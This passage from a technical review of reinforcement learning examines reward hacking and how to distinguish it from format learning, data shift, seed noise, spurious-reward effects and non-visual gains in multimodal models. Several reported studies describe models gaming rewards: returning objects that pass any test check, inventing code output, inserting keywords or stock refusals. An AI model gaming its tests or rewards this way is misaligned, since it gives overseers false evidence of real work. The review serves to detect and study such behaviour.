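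The runs also lasted the same number of epochs, and at 2 billion parameters GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward. With more training, it might have reached the same hacking rate as RLOO. A fairer test would run GRPO with and without the division, keep the KL penalty the same, and compare checkpoints with equal reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained text-only models on arithmetic with a verifier that gave a reward of 1 to correct answers and to any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "python", the models learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When it was "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below that of normal training.

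Egashira and colleagues used DAPO for their main experiments and report similar results with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their groups of four, a single rewarded response has an advantage of 1.73 with this division and 0.75 without it. The similar results suggest that the size of the advantage doesn't determine whether a model learns the shortcut.

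Omitting the division can still affect what a policy learns. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter text model trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.3% to 0% when the division was omitted. Neither reward was deliberately flawed, but if the format reward had been the shortcut, the division would have helped the model learn it.

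### Why DAPO improved with size

Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's improvement to its separate upper and lower clip limits, which they think let larger models keep their responses varied. However, they report a single clip range of 0.2 for DAPO, which does not fit this explanation. They state that, apart from this range and DAPO's loss, all settings match GRPO's.

If that list is complete, the two algorithms differed only in how they weighted words. In a group with the 8-word phrase and seven 80-word answers, GRPO gives the phrase one-eighth of the total weight, while DAPO gives it 8/568, or 1.4%. That should have made DAPO slower to learn the phrase, but at 2 billion parameters it learned the phrase faster than GRPO. DAPO's improvement with size therefore has no convincing explanation yet, and repeated runs are needed to rule out chance.

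### Other comparisons of algorithms

*ProRetrieval* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write search programs for an online shop and found DAPO more stable than GRPO. Both algorithms reached a score of about 0.81. GRPO's score declined after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, as the model found useless programs that still earned reward, while DAPO's stayed level. On a second task, searching email, both remained stable. The paper suggests that DAPO's clip limits restrain increases in probability, but a higher upper limit allows larger increases.

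*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that under GRPO with a small KL penalty, responses became short and sometimes contained no reasoning. The paper attributes this to GRPO's equal weighting of responses and reports that DAPO's weighting reduced the problem.

GRPO can also fail almost completely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the verifier already accepted many wrong responses from the SFT baseline. GRPO raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the pattern was the same across all five random seeds. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model learned the same loophole whether it was trained with RLOO or GRPO.

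Changing the algorithm also did little to help when training labels were wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), half the labels were incorrect, and none of four alternatives to GRPO, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, beat it by more than 1%.

Yao and colleagues cite *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) as further evidence that algorithm rankings change with model size. That study of about 240 runs found such changes, but it did not test flawed rewards or run its online reinforcement learning method at the two largest sizes. It estimates that varying the training loss changes results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 points for model size.

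These results give little reason to choose an algorithm for its resistance to reward hacking, since both GRPO and DAPO have failed under some conditions. A developer who distrusts a reward gains more from checking the independent measure often.

### What larger models improve

Yao and colleagues also trained models of four sizes with their two main safety rewards. The outcome-only reward mostly scores the decision to answer or refuse, and the answer-aware reward adds a comparison with a reference response. All these runs used GRPO and the clean data, which exclude ambiguous items. ROG is the mean change from the SFT baseline in the judge's 0 to 10 score, and a dash marks a value that the paper plots but doesn't state.

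| Parameters | Outcome-only: RHR | ROG | Worse rate | Answer-aware: RHR | ROG | Worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | −0.98 | – | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | – | – | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | – | – | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | −0.64 | 54.9% | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

From the smallest model to the largest, RHR fell by 57% with the outcome-only reward and by 53% with the answer-aware reward. Most of the decline had occurred by 8 billion parameters. With the outcome-only reward, RHR fell only another 0.8 percentage points between 8 and 32 billion parameters, far less than sampling error. The 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-aware reward had an RHR of 16.6%, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward.

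The other measures improved less. With the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model still scored below its own baseline on 54.9% of items, three times its RHR. Many of its responses therefore got worse without meeting the judge's definition of hacking, possibly because this reward favours brief answers, which may be acceptable but less useful than the baseline's.

RHR may also overstate how much size helps, because a larger model probably makes fewer mistakes before reinforcement learning begins. ROG, which compares each model with its own baseline, shows no steady trend across the four sizes with the answer-aware reward. The 2-billion-parameter baseline also differed from the others because the researchers fine-tuned it with 4-bit weights, a lower-precision format that saves memory.

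In the fixed-phrase test, using a larger model did not help GRPO or RLOO. Refusing with a stock phrase takes no skill, and good answers earned no reward, so a more capable model had no better way to earn reward.

### Where size may not help

Greater ability could also help a model exploit a reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained text-only coding models with GRPO on an incomplete set of program tests. The models could hack these tests, passing them without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that the test program treats as equal to any expected answer. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. By then, about 65% of its solutions were hacks. In this study, larger models began to reason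 explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them, but that alone does not show that they hack more than smaller ones.

Whether size helps may depend on the skill the shortcut requires. Any of the Qwen3-VL models can refuse a request, but a small coding model may not be able to come up with a trick that fools the tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 mostly text-only studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that a policy too weak to produce a shortcut cannot exploit it. A larger model may therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its extra ability helps mainly with the real task or with the shortcut.

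Model size made no difference in a study that used an AI judge as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained text-only policies on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each response against a list of criteria. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of GPT-4o mini's newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. There was no such rise when a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with a stronger judge.

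*SpecBench* (2026), a test of finished coding agents, agrees better with Yao and colleagues, since more capable agents hacked less. However, none of this evidence comes from comparing training runs. Agents also hacked more when a task required a longer program, which fits the idea that models take shortcuts more often when the honest solution is hard for them.

These findings come from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The survey also describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted a shortcut that Qwen models of similar size learned, so model family may matter as much as size.

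### Ambiguous items

In the safety data, an ambiguous item is a request that a labelling model classed as low or medium risk. Yao and colleagues added such items to both the training and test sets, and the RHR rose in every comparison below.

| Reward | Parameters | Clean data | With ambiguous items | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 2 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 5.5 |
| Outcome-only | 4 billion | 33.2% | 39.3% | 6.1 |
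| Answer-aware | 2 billion | 25.5% | 30.6% | 5.1 |
| Answer-aware | 4 billion | 16.6% | 19.9% | 3.3 |
| Answer-aware | 8 billion | 14.5% | 19.5% | 5.0 |
| Answer-aware | 32 billion | 11.9% | 15.8% | 3.9 |

Most of these increases are individually within sampling error, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. Yao and colleagues attribute them to the reward rather than to the difficulty of the items. The outcome-only reward does give a higher reward for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it, and the models refused more often on the ambiguous data.

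The answer-aware reward's decision score favours answering, so it should have removed much of the increase if that preference for refusal were the main cause. At 2 billion parameters, however, the increase was almost the same, at 5.1 points compared with 5.5. The length penalty in both rewards still favours short refusals, so the reward may be partly responsible, but the comparison doesn't show that it is the only cause.

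The harder test set could account for the whole increase. It contains 330 clearly harmless or risky items, in the same proportions as the clean test set, and 182 ambiguous ones. If the outcome-only model with 2 billion parameters still had an RHR of 42.6% on the 330 clear items, a rate of 58% on the ambiguous items would bring its overall RHR to 48.1%. A model that had never trained on ambiguous items might fail on them just as often.

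The judge's instructions may raise that rate further. The judge compares each response with a reference that answers the ambiguous request, so it may count a refusal as a failure even where people would disagree about the right response. Training also lasted longer with the ambiguous data, because that set has 906 prompts instead of 649 and the number of epochs stayed at five.

Research on incorrect labels partly supports the view that the reward matters more than the difficulty of the data. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Random errors largely average out, but a consistent preference for refusal does not. Tolerance for random errors varies, however, and an 8-billion-parameter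 Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Yao and colleagues could separate the two explanations without training another model by testing the clean-data model on the 512-item set and the model trained with ambiguous items on the 320-item set. If the first model's RHR also rises to about 48%, the test items explain the increase. If the second model's RHR on the clean items is well above 42.6%, training on ambiguous items has also made the model worse at requests whose risk is clear.

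## Ruling out format learning, data shift and chance

A harder test set can raise the failure rate even if the policy hasn't changed. Format learning, differences between training and test questions, and noise can also make reward and task results diverge. A developer should check for these before concluding that the policy has exploited the reward. Most of the checks need no new training run.

### Learning the answer format

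In Yao and colleagues' chart run with a format-only reward, reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The accuracy gain divided by the reward gain was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for answer-aware rewards. As a hypothetical example, a rise in reward from 0.10 to 0.47 and in accuracy from 64% to 70.4% would fit the format-only figures, since 0.064 ÷ 0.37 is about 0.17.

The ratio is a poor way to compare different rewards. Doubling every reward would halve the ratio without changing the model, and an answer-aware reward will naturally follow accuracy more closely because it partly measures accuracy. The paper also does not give the size of the chart test set. If the set had 200 questions, the 95% margin for the difference between two separate samples would be about 9 points. The rise from 64% to 70.4% is within that margin, so even this small gain is uncertain.

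Many developers combine format and accuracy in one reward:

reward = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × accuracy

The grading program usually looks for the answer in a marked box, so it counts a correct answer outside the box as wrong. In the invented example below, the model is equally likely to use the box whether its answer is right or wrong.

| Stage | Answers in the box | Correct answers anywhere | Correct answers in the box | Reward |
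|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 50% | 15% | 0.225 |
| After learning the format | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| After also improving at the task | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0.80 |

Learning the format more than triples the reward, although the model still works out only half the answers. A third of this increase appears in the accuracy term, so plotting the two terms separately doesn't fully reveal the cause. The real 10-point improvement in the last row adds only 0.05 to the reward.

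### Strict and lenient scoring

Scoring the same responses under two rules separates format learning from better problem solving. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) used this method on text-only models trained to solve mathematics problems. The strict rule, like the reward, counts a response as correct only if the right answer appears in the required format. The lenient rule looks for an answer in a box, then in answer tags, and otherwise takes the last number in the response. Strict accuracy was close to lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of responses in the required format.

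After GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 benchmark rose by 0.13 and lenient accuracy by 0.03. On GSM8K itself, they rose by 0.23 and 0.05. In one example, the original model correctly calculated 7 but left out the answer tags, and the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them. Across five training runs, strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.04 to 0.13, while lenient accuracy changed by between −0.02 and +0.04.

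Lenient scoring can also be wrong. Taking the last number as the answer can give credit for a wrong response that ends with the right figure, or miss a correct answer if the model adds another number afterward. For chart questions, a lenient rule also has to handle units and percentages. A developer should therefore read a sample of the responses on which the two rules disagree.

Another check is to show the original model a few worked examples in the prompt. When Du and colleagues did this, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. Worked examples can improve more than format, so the comparison doesn't isolate format learning, but it does show how much accuracy the developer could have gained without changing the model's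 weights.

Format learning is a less likely explanation when the supervised fine-tuning baseline already follows the format. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal model to name the emotions of people in videos. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught it the required format and brought its benchmark score to 62.52. Reinforcement learning with a format reward alone lowered the score to 59.22. An accuracy reward alone raised it to 63.35, and both rewards together raised it to 66.49.

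The test has 532 items, so sampling error could be up to about 4 points on each score, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The accuracy reward also uses the benchmark's own formula, so the benchmark is a weak independent measure. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that a format reward alone helps once the model knows the format. A developer can measure format compliance in the SFT baseline before reinforcement learning. If compliance is already near 100%, learning the format can't explain much of a later rise in reward.

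### Saturated rewards and different questions

A reward near its maximum has little room to rise, but the policy may still be changing. Suppose the policy answers each training question correctly 95% of the time. The probability that all eight responses in a group are correct is then 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about a third of the groups still contain a mistake and lead to weight updates. At 99%, only about 8% do. Accuracy on harder held-out questions can rise or fall while the reward curve looks flat. In one multimodal run, described in the next section, the reward saturated by step 13.

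A flat curve may also reflect the training schedule. Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau to a learning rate that shrank toward zero, which made each update smaller. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model. Format compliance rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. In their main run, about 86% of the change in the internal features they tracked occurred in the first 50 steps, and most of those features related to formatting. An evaluation soon after the model has learned the format can therefore miss slower improvement on the task.

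Differences between training and test questions can separate the curves in either direction. In one heavily trained run by Du and colleagues, responses to training questions shrank from 205 to 9 tokens while the reward stayed high, but the same checkpoints still produced solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500. Someone looking only at the training responses would have concluded that the model no longer worked through problems.

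To detect such differences, the developer can run the reward function on held-out questions from the same source as the training data. If the reward rises only on the training questions, the policy may have memorised their answers. If it rises equally on the held-out questions but the external benchmark doesn't improve, memorisation is unlikely. The benchmark may contain a different kind of question, or the policy may be earning reward for something other than doing the task. Lenient scores on the held-out questions help distinguish these cases by measuring whether the model has improved on the kind of question it trained on.

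A reward can also be too high without the policy exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a text-only coding experiment in which incomplete program tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The reward for incorrect programs did not grow over 800 steps. Growth would have suggested that the policy was learning to write incorrect programs that pass the tests.

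Training for one task can also lower results on a related one. Across nine test sets, *AffectGPT-R1* improved on all five that measure basic or fine-grained emotions, in one case from 78.80 to 93.75, but declined by 0.2 to 1.9 points on all four that measure whether sentiment is positive or negative. Lian and colleagues attribute the decline to a reward designed for naming emotions. A developer who tested only sentiment would have seen divergence even though the model had improved at its intended task.

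These causes are easier to distinguish if the developer plots the following curves separately:

- Each term of the reward, such as format and accuracy.
- Strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and format compliance on held-out questions.
- Total reward on training questions and on held-out questions from the same source.
- The share of groups in which every response gets the same reward.
- Response length on training and held-out questions.
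- The share of wrong answers that the reward accepts, where an answer key exists.

### Random seeds and evaluation settings

Evaluating the same model twice can give very different scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine text-only models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 questions, so one question changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

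They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on benchmarks of this size. If a single run has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is still about 7 points. That margin doesn't include the variation that would come from using different questions or repeating the training.

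Evaluation settings can matter as much as the seed. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware changed them by up to 8. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers can change scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. In an audit they describe, four configurations of widely used answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

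When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under matched settings, many gains shrank. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the improvements reported for several reinforcement learning methods were within the starting model's own variation between seeds. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models without instruction training, but these models often still performed worse than the instruction-trained versions.

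A badly measured baseline can by itself produce an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores reported in seven popular papers on text-only reinforcement learning with official or standardised results. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much too low, and in several the trained model scored below the correctly measured baseline. Likely causes include the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature and a short output limit. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not always like for like, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples.

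No one appears to have retested multimodal gains on a similar scale. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) comes closest in one respect, because it evaluates 13 open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters side by side. Most of them always output the most likely next word, so their responses don't vary between evaluation runs, but results could still vary between training runs.

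*DyCo-RL* (2026) accounts for this variation by using three training seeds and fixed evaluation settings to compare ordinary GRPO with a modified version on multimodal models. The modified version raised the average score from 47.4 to 49.2 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 55.8 to 58.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model. It was better on every benchmark, with modest variation between seeds. A difference of about 2 points can therefore persist across repeated training runs, but three seeds are few, and the scores compare two training methods, not a model before and after training. In the experiment on click rewards described earlier, by contrast, differences of up to 1.42 points reversed with another seed.

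Like *Same Reward, Different Skills*, reports should state how many training runs support each result and whether the error margins include variation between runs or only between test questions.

### Accuracy that rises with random rewards

Accuracy can also improve when the reward contains no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 13.8 points from a format reward and 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers. The same spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

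Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a word's probability. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel out, because a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. With a clip range of 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, clipping restricts decreases for this word but not increases. Words that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math models often write code as part of their reasoning without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, results improved because training strengthened this habit, which happened to help.

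*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the model had already seen the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When the Qwen model was then trained on newly generated calculations, its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random or wrong ones, and collapsed with inverted ones.

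Memorised questions may not be the whole explanation either. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's word choices are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

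Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt with no useful content improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak and colleagues question the baselines in *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers, so part of the gain from random rewards may come from overcoming a poor prompt or answer format.

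These findings make it harder to attribute a gain to the reward. If random rewards raise a score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raise it by 29.1, only the 7.7-point difference is clear evidence that the correctness signal helped. The effect also depends on the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. They recommend running comparisons with random and format-only rewards, testing more than one model family, and using benchmarks published after the model's training data were collected.

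The experiments with random rewards used only text, so the size of the effect in multimodal models is uncertain. Lian and colleagues saw a decline with a format-only reward, which suggests that a model with thorough supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have less to gain. In the chart experiment by Yao and colleagues, however, accuracy rose slightly under a reward that ignored the answer. Format learning or a more general effect of training could explain that rise, and a run with random rewards would help distinguish them. If another training run is too expensive, the developer can at least test the SFT baseline with several prompt wordings and a few worked examples, and compare the trained model with the best result.

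## Testing whether the gain depends on the image

A gain can persist across repeated runs and still have little to do with images. Whether the trained model uses the image when it answers a test question should be tested separately from whether it learned its new ability from the images in training. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning on geometry problems with the figures missing may get better at setting up equations, then apply that skill to the figures in the test, so it uses images at test without having learned from any during that training.

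A developer can find out whether the model uses images by comparing its test scores with and without them, which takes only another evaluation. Finding out whether it learned from images takes another training run. The developer trains a second model in the same way, but with the images removed or replaced by a blank canvas, and then tests both models with real images.

### Training on gray canvases

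Ye, Jiang and colleagues ran both controls in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (October 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with figures, and rewarded correct answers. Each run paired the training questions with their real figures, captions of the figures, no images or a uniform gray canvas. The table gives the average gain on 601 held-out problems across three runs per condition. The untrained model's accuracy was 0.175 with images and 0.068 without them.

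| Training input | Gain when tested with images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | +0.238 | 100% | +0.036 |
| Captions | +0.171 | 72% | +0.037 |
| No image | +0.137 | 57% | +0.044 |
| Gray canvas | +0.125 | 52% | +0.032 |

Training on gray canvases produced about half the gain of training on real figures. Hardly any of the gain remained when the test images were missing, so the models trained on gray canvases do use the figures in the test. They could already read figures to some extent before reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 0.235 to 0.483 after training on real images and to 0.428 after training on gray canvases, which is 78% of the gain from real images (95% interval 64% to 92%), though each condition had only one run.

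Format learning explains at most part of the blind gain. Gray-canvas training still produced 51% of the real-image gain on the 497 questions where the grading program could already extract an answer from the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's response.

A model trained with real figures may learn to solve the same problems in a different way from one trained blind, so the 52% doesn't mean that the other 48% of the gain came from using the images. But when blind training does this well, a rise in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence of better perception.

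### Whether a blind gain is a real improvement

A blind-trained policy may have learned shortcuts in the text. It may also have become better at reasoning or at stating its answers, which is a real improvement even though it isn't visual. Removing the test images helps separate these explanations, because a text shortcut should work just as well without an image. On Geometry3K, most of the gain disappeared when the images were removed, which favors better reasoning or better-stated answers over text shortcuts.

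*SeePhys Pro* reports similar gains in physics. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 problems that GPT-5-mini had selected as needing their diagrams. In the blind runs, they replaced every diagram with a black image. The test contains each problem in several versions, from text only to a single image containing the diagram and the handwritten question. Accuracy on the text-only version rose from 9.9% to 18.3% with normal training and to 20.9% with blind training. On the single-image version, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% and 13.0%, respectively. The researchers attribute most of the gain to general problem solving, such as choosing the right physical law and manipulating equations.

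They also point out that the gap between the text and visual versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 with normal training and 7.9 with blind training. The gap widened partly because scores rose overall. Accuracy on the visual version was 65% of accuracy on the text version before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training. These ratios don't suggest better grounding either, but they worsened much less than the gap in points.

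In a further control, the researchers also deleted text from the training questions. The largest blind gain on MathVerse, a benchmark of math problems with diagrams, fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to nearly zero with all of it deleted. They interpret this as evidence that blind training exploits textual cues and regularities in the dataset. However, deleting the text also removes the problems on which a model could practise reasoning, so the gain would also fall if it came from that practice.

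Blind supervised training can help too. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning without images, added before the usual stage with images, improves the final results. The researchers suggest that the model learns to follow instructions in the first stage and can then concentrate on the visual task. They advise against making this standard practice because blind training encourages a model to answer when it should notice that an image is missing. A benchmark that always supplies an image would not detect this problem.

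### Audio and video models

*What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same controls to audio models, using silence in place of blank images. The table shows its results for GRPO on two multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over three seeds. Each gain is in percentage points over the untrained model under the same test conditions.

| Model and benchmark | Trained and tested with audio | Trained on silence, tested with audio | Trained with audio, tested on silence |
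|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, MMAU | +14.8 | +7.6 | +11.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, MMAR | +7.2 | +2.1 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAU | +8.0 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAR | +3.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 |

On MMAU, training on silence produced about half the gain, much as training on gray canvases did on Geometry3K. The results differ in the last column, where about three-quarters of Qwen2-Audio's gain on MMAU remained when the test audio was silent, compared with 15% of the Geometry3K gain when the test images were missing. Text shortcuts are therefore a more likely explanation for the gain on MMAU.

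Many of these shortcuts seem to come from the answer options. When Chen and colleagues removed the options from the test and had an AI judge grade free-form answers, Qwen2-Audio's gain on MMAU shrank from 14.8 points to 2.3. When they also trained the model without options, the gain was 2.0 points. Part of the original gain also came from learning the answer format, since the share of answers that matched none of the options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%.

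The paper concludes that this kind of training does not teach models to listen, but its results for individual questions are more mixed. After some exclusions, Chen and colleagues examined 122 MMAU questions that Qwen2-Audio got right only after GRPO training. When given silence instead of the audio, the trained model got 69 of them wrong again, so those correct answers did depend on the sound. But it could answer only 7 of the 69 without the answer options.

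Selecting training questions that need audio may not be enough to prevent this. AudioMCQ, an open model trained on questions selected this way, gained 5.0 points on MMAU with audio and 6.4 with silence instead. In *Omni-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni scored nearly as high on audio questions after training on text-only science questions (68.2%) as after training on questions with audio (68.6%).

No one appears to have published a blind-training experiment with reinforcement learning on a video model. Existing video studies remove the video only at test time, or shuffle the frames to check whether their order matters. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) comes closest by training a model on visually grounded questions. The researchers read samples of the model's reasoning and found that it referred to the video, whereas an earlier model, Video-R1, relied mainly on the question and the answer options.

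### Choosing test questions that need the image

If the test questions can be answered from the text, a high score without images says little about how training changed the model. A developer should therefore measure how much the image matters before training. The obvious measure is blind accuracy divided by accuracy with images, but on multiple-choice questions it gives credit for guessing. Ye and colleagues subtract the accuracy expected from chance:

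chance-corrected blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

Chance is 1/k for questions with k options, averaged over the questions, and zero for free-form answers. A retention of 0 means the model does no better than chance without the image, and 1 means removing the image makes no difference. The values below are for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions.

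| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Without images, the model keeps almost the same share of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, as on MathVerse. But it keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two-thirds on MathVerse. Gains on BLINK or MMStar are therefore harder to achieve from text alone than gains on MathVerse.

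Retention becomes unstable when accuracy with images is close to chance. On BLINK, its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45 because the model scores only 11.6 points above chance with images. Another model, InternVL3-9B, scored 2.6 points above chance on one set of questions, which produced a meaningless retention of −2.4. The result can also depend on what chance level is assumed. Retention on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, is 0.79 if chance is zero and −0.26 if chance is 50%, as it would be for yes-or-no questions.

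Retention also depends on the model, since a small model may need the images on a benchmark that a larger one can answer from text alone. The developer should therefore measure retention on the model about to be trained. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about videos, the four models that did best from text alone scored 82% to 85%, and adding video frames changed their accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. Two weaker models, which scored 62.5% and 53.2% from text alone, gained 12.5 and 6.7 points from the frames.

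Video questions may also need less of the video than they seem to. In *Video-Index* (2026), accuracy on the widely used Video-MME benchmark is 56.7% both without video and with a single frame, and 70.2% with 32 frames. Each question has four options, so the corrected retention is about 0.70. Open-ended questions are harder to answer without the video. On *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models on brief events, six models without video scored only 1.3% to 11.0% on the open-ended part and did better on the multiple-choice part.

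The blind score also depends on how the developer removes the input. A low score can come from refusals instead of failed guesses, so *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counts answers, refusals and empty responses separately. It finds that 79% of GPT-5.5's responses without images were empty. *Watch Before You Answer* uses a prompt stating that no video is available and that the model must choose the most plausible option. A blank input can itself affect the responses, so *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) omits the audio instead of replacing it with silence. Ye and colleagues found that their models refused some questions when the image was missing but gave a fixed default answer when it was replaced with a gray canvas.

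### Pairs of images with one changed fact

A more direct test uses two images that differ in one fact. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a coordinate plot shows eight labeled points, and the question is: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second image, K8 is still the lowest point but is at (6, −1), so the answer is 6. The model gets credit for the pair only if it answers both correctly.

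A model that ignores the image receives identical input both times. If it always outputs its most likely answer, it gives the same answer twice, and that answer can't be both −1 and 6, so its pair accuracy is zero. Random guessing can score above zero. A model that guessed at random among the 14 possible coordinates would get both right about once in 196 pairs, and with only two possible answers it would get both right a quarter of the time.

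A developer can vary how much help the question gives in finding the point:

- In cued readout, an arrow marks the point, and the model only has to read its coordinate.
- In named-point questions, the model gets the label, such as K8, and has to locate it.
- In discovery questions, the model gets only a relation, such as "the smallest y-coordinate", and has to work out which point fits.

Ye and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter Geometry3K models on 300 cued pairs and 600 named-point pairs. Training with real images raised accuracy on the cued pairs by 0.143, and training on gray canvases raised it by 0.138. On the named-point pairs, training with real images raised accuracy by 0.018, while training on gray canvases lowered it by 0.028. Ordinary training thus made the models better at reading a marked value, which they could learn without real images, but hardly changed their ability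 to find a named point. The larger model improved slightly at finding named points, by 0.035, when trained with real images.

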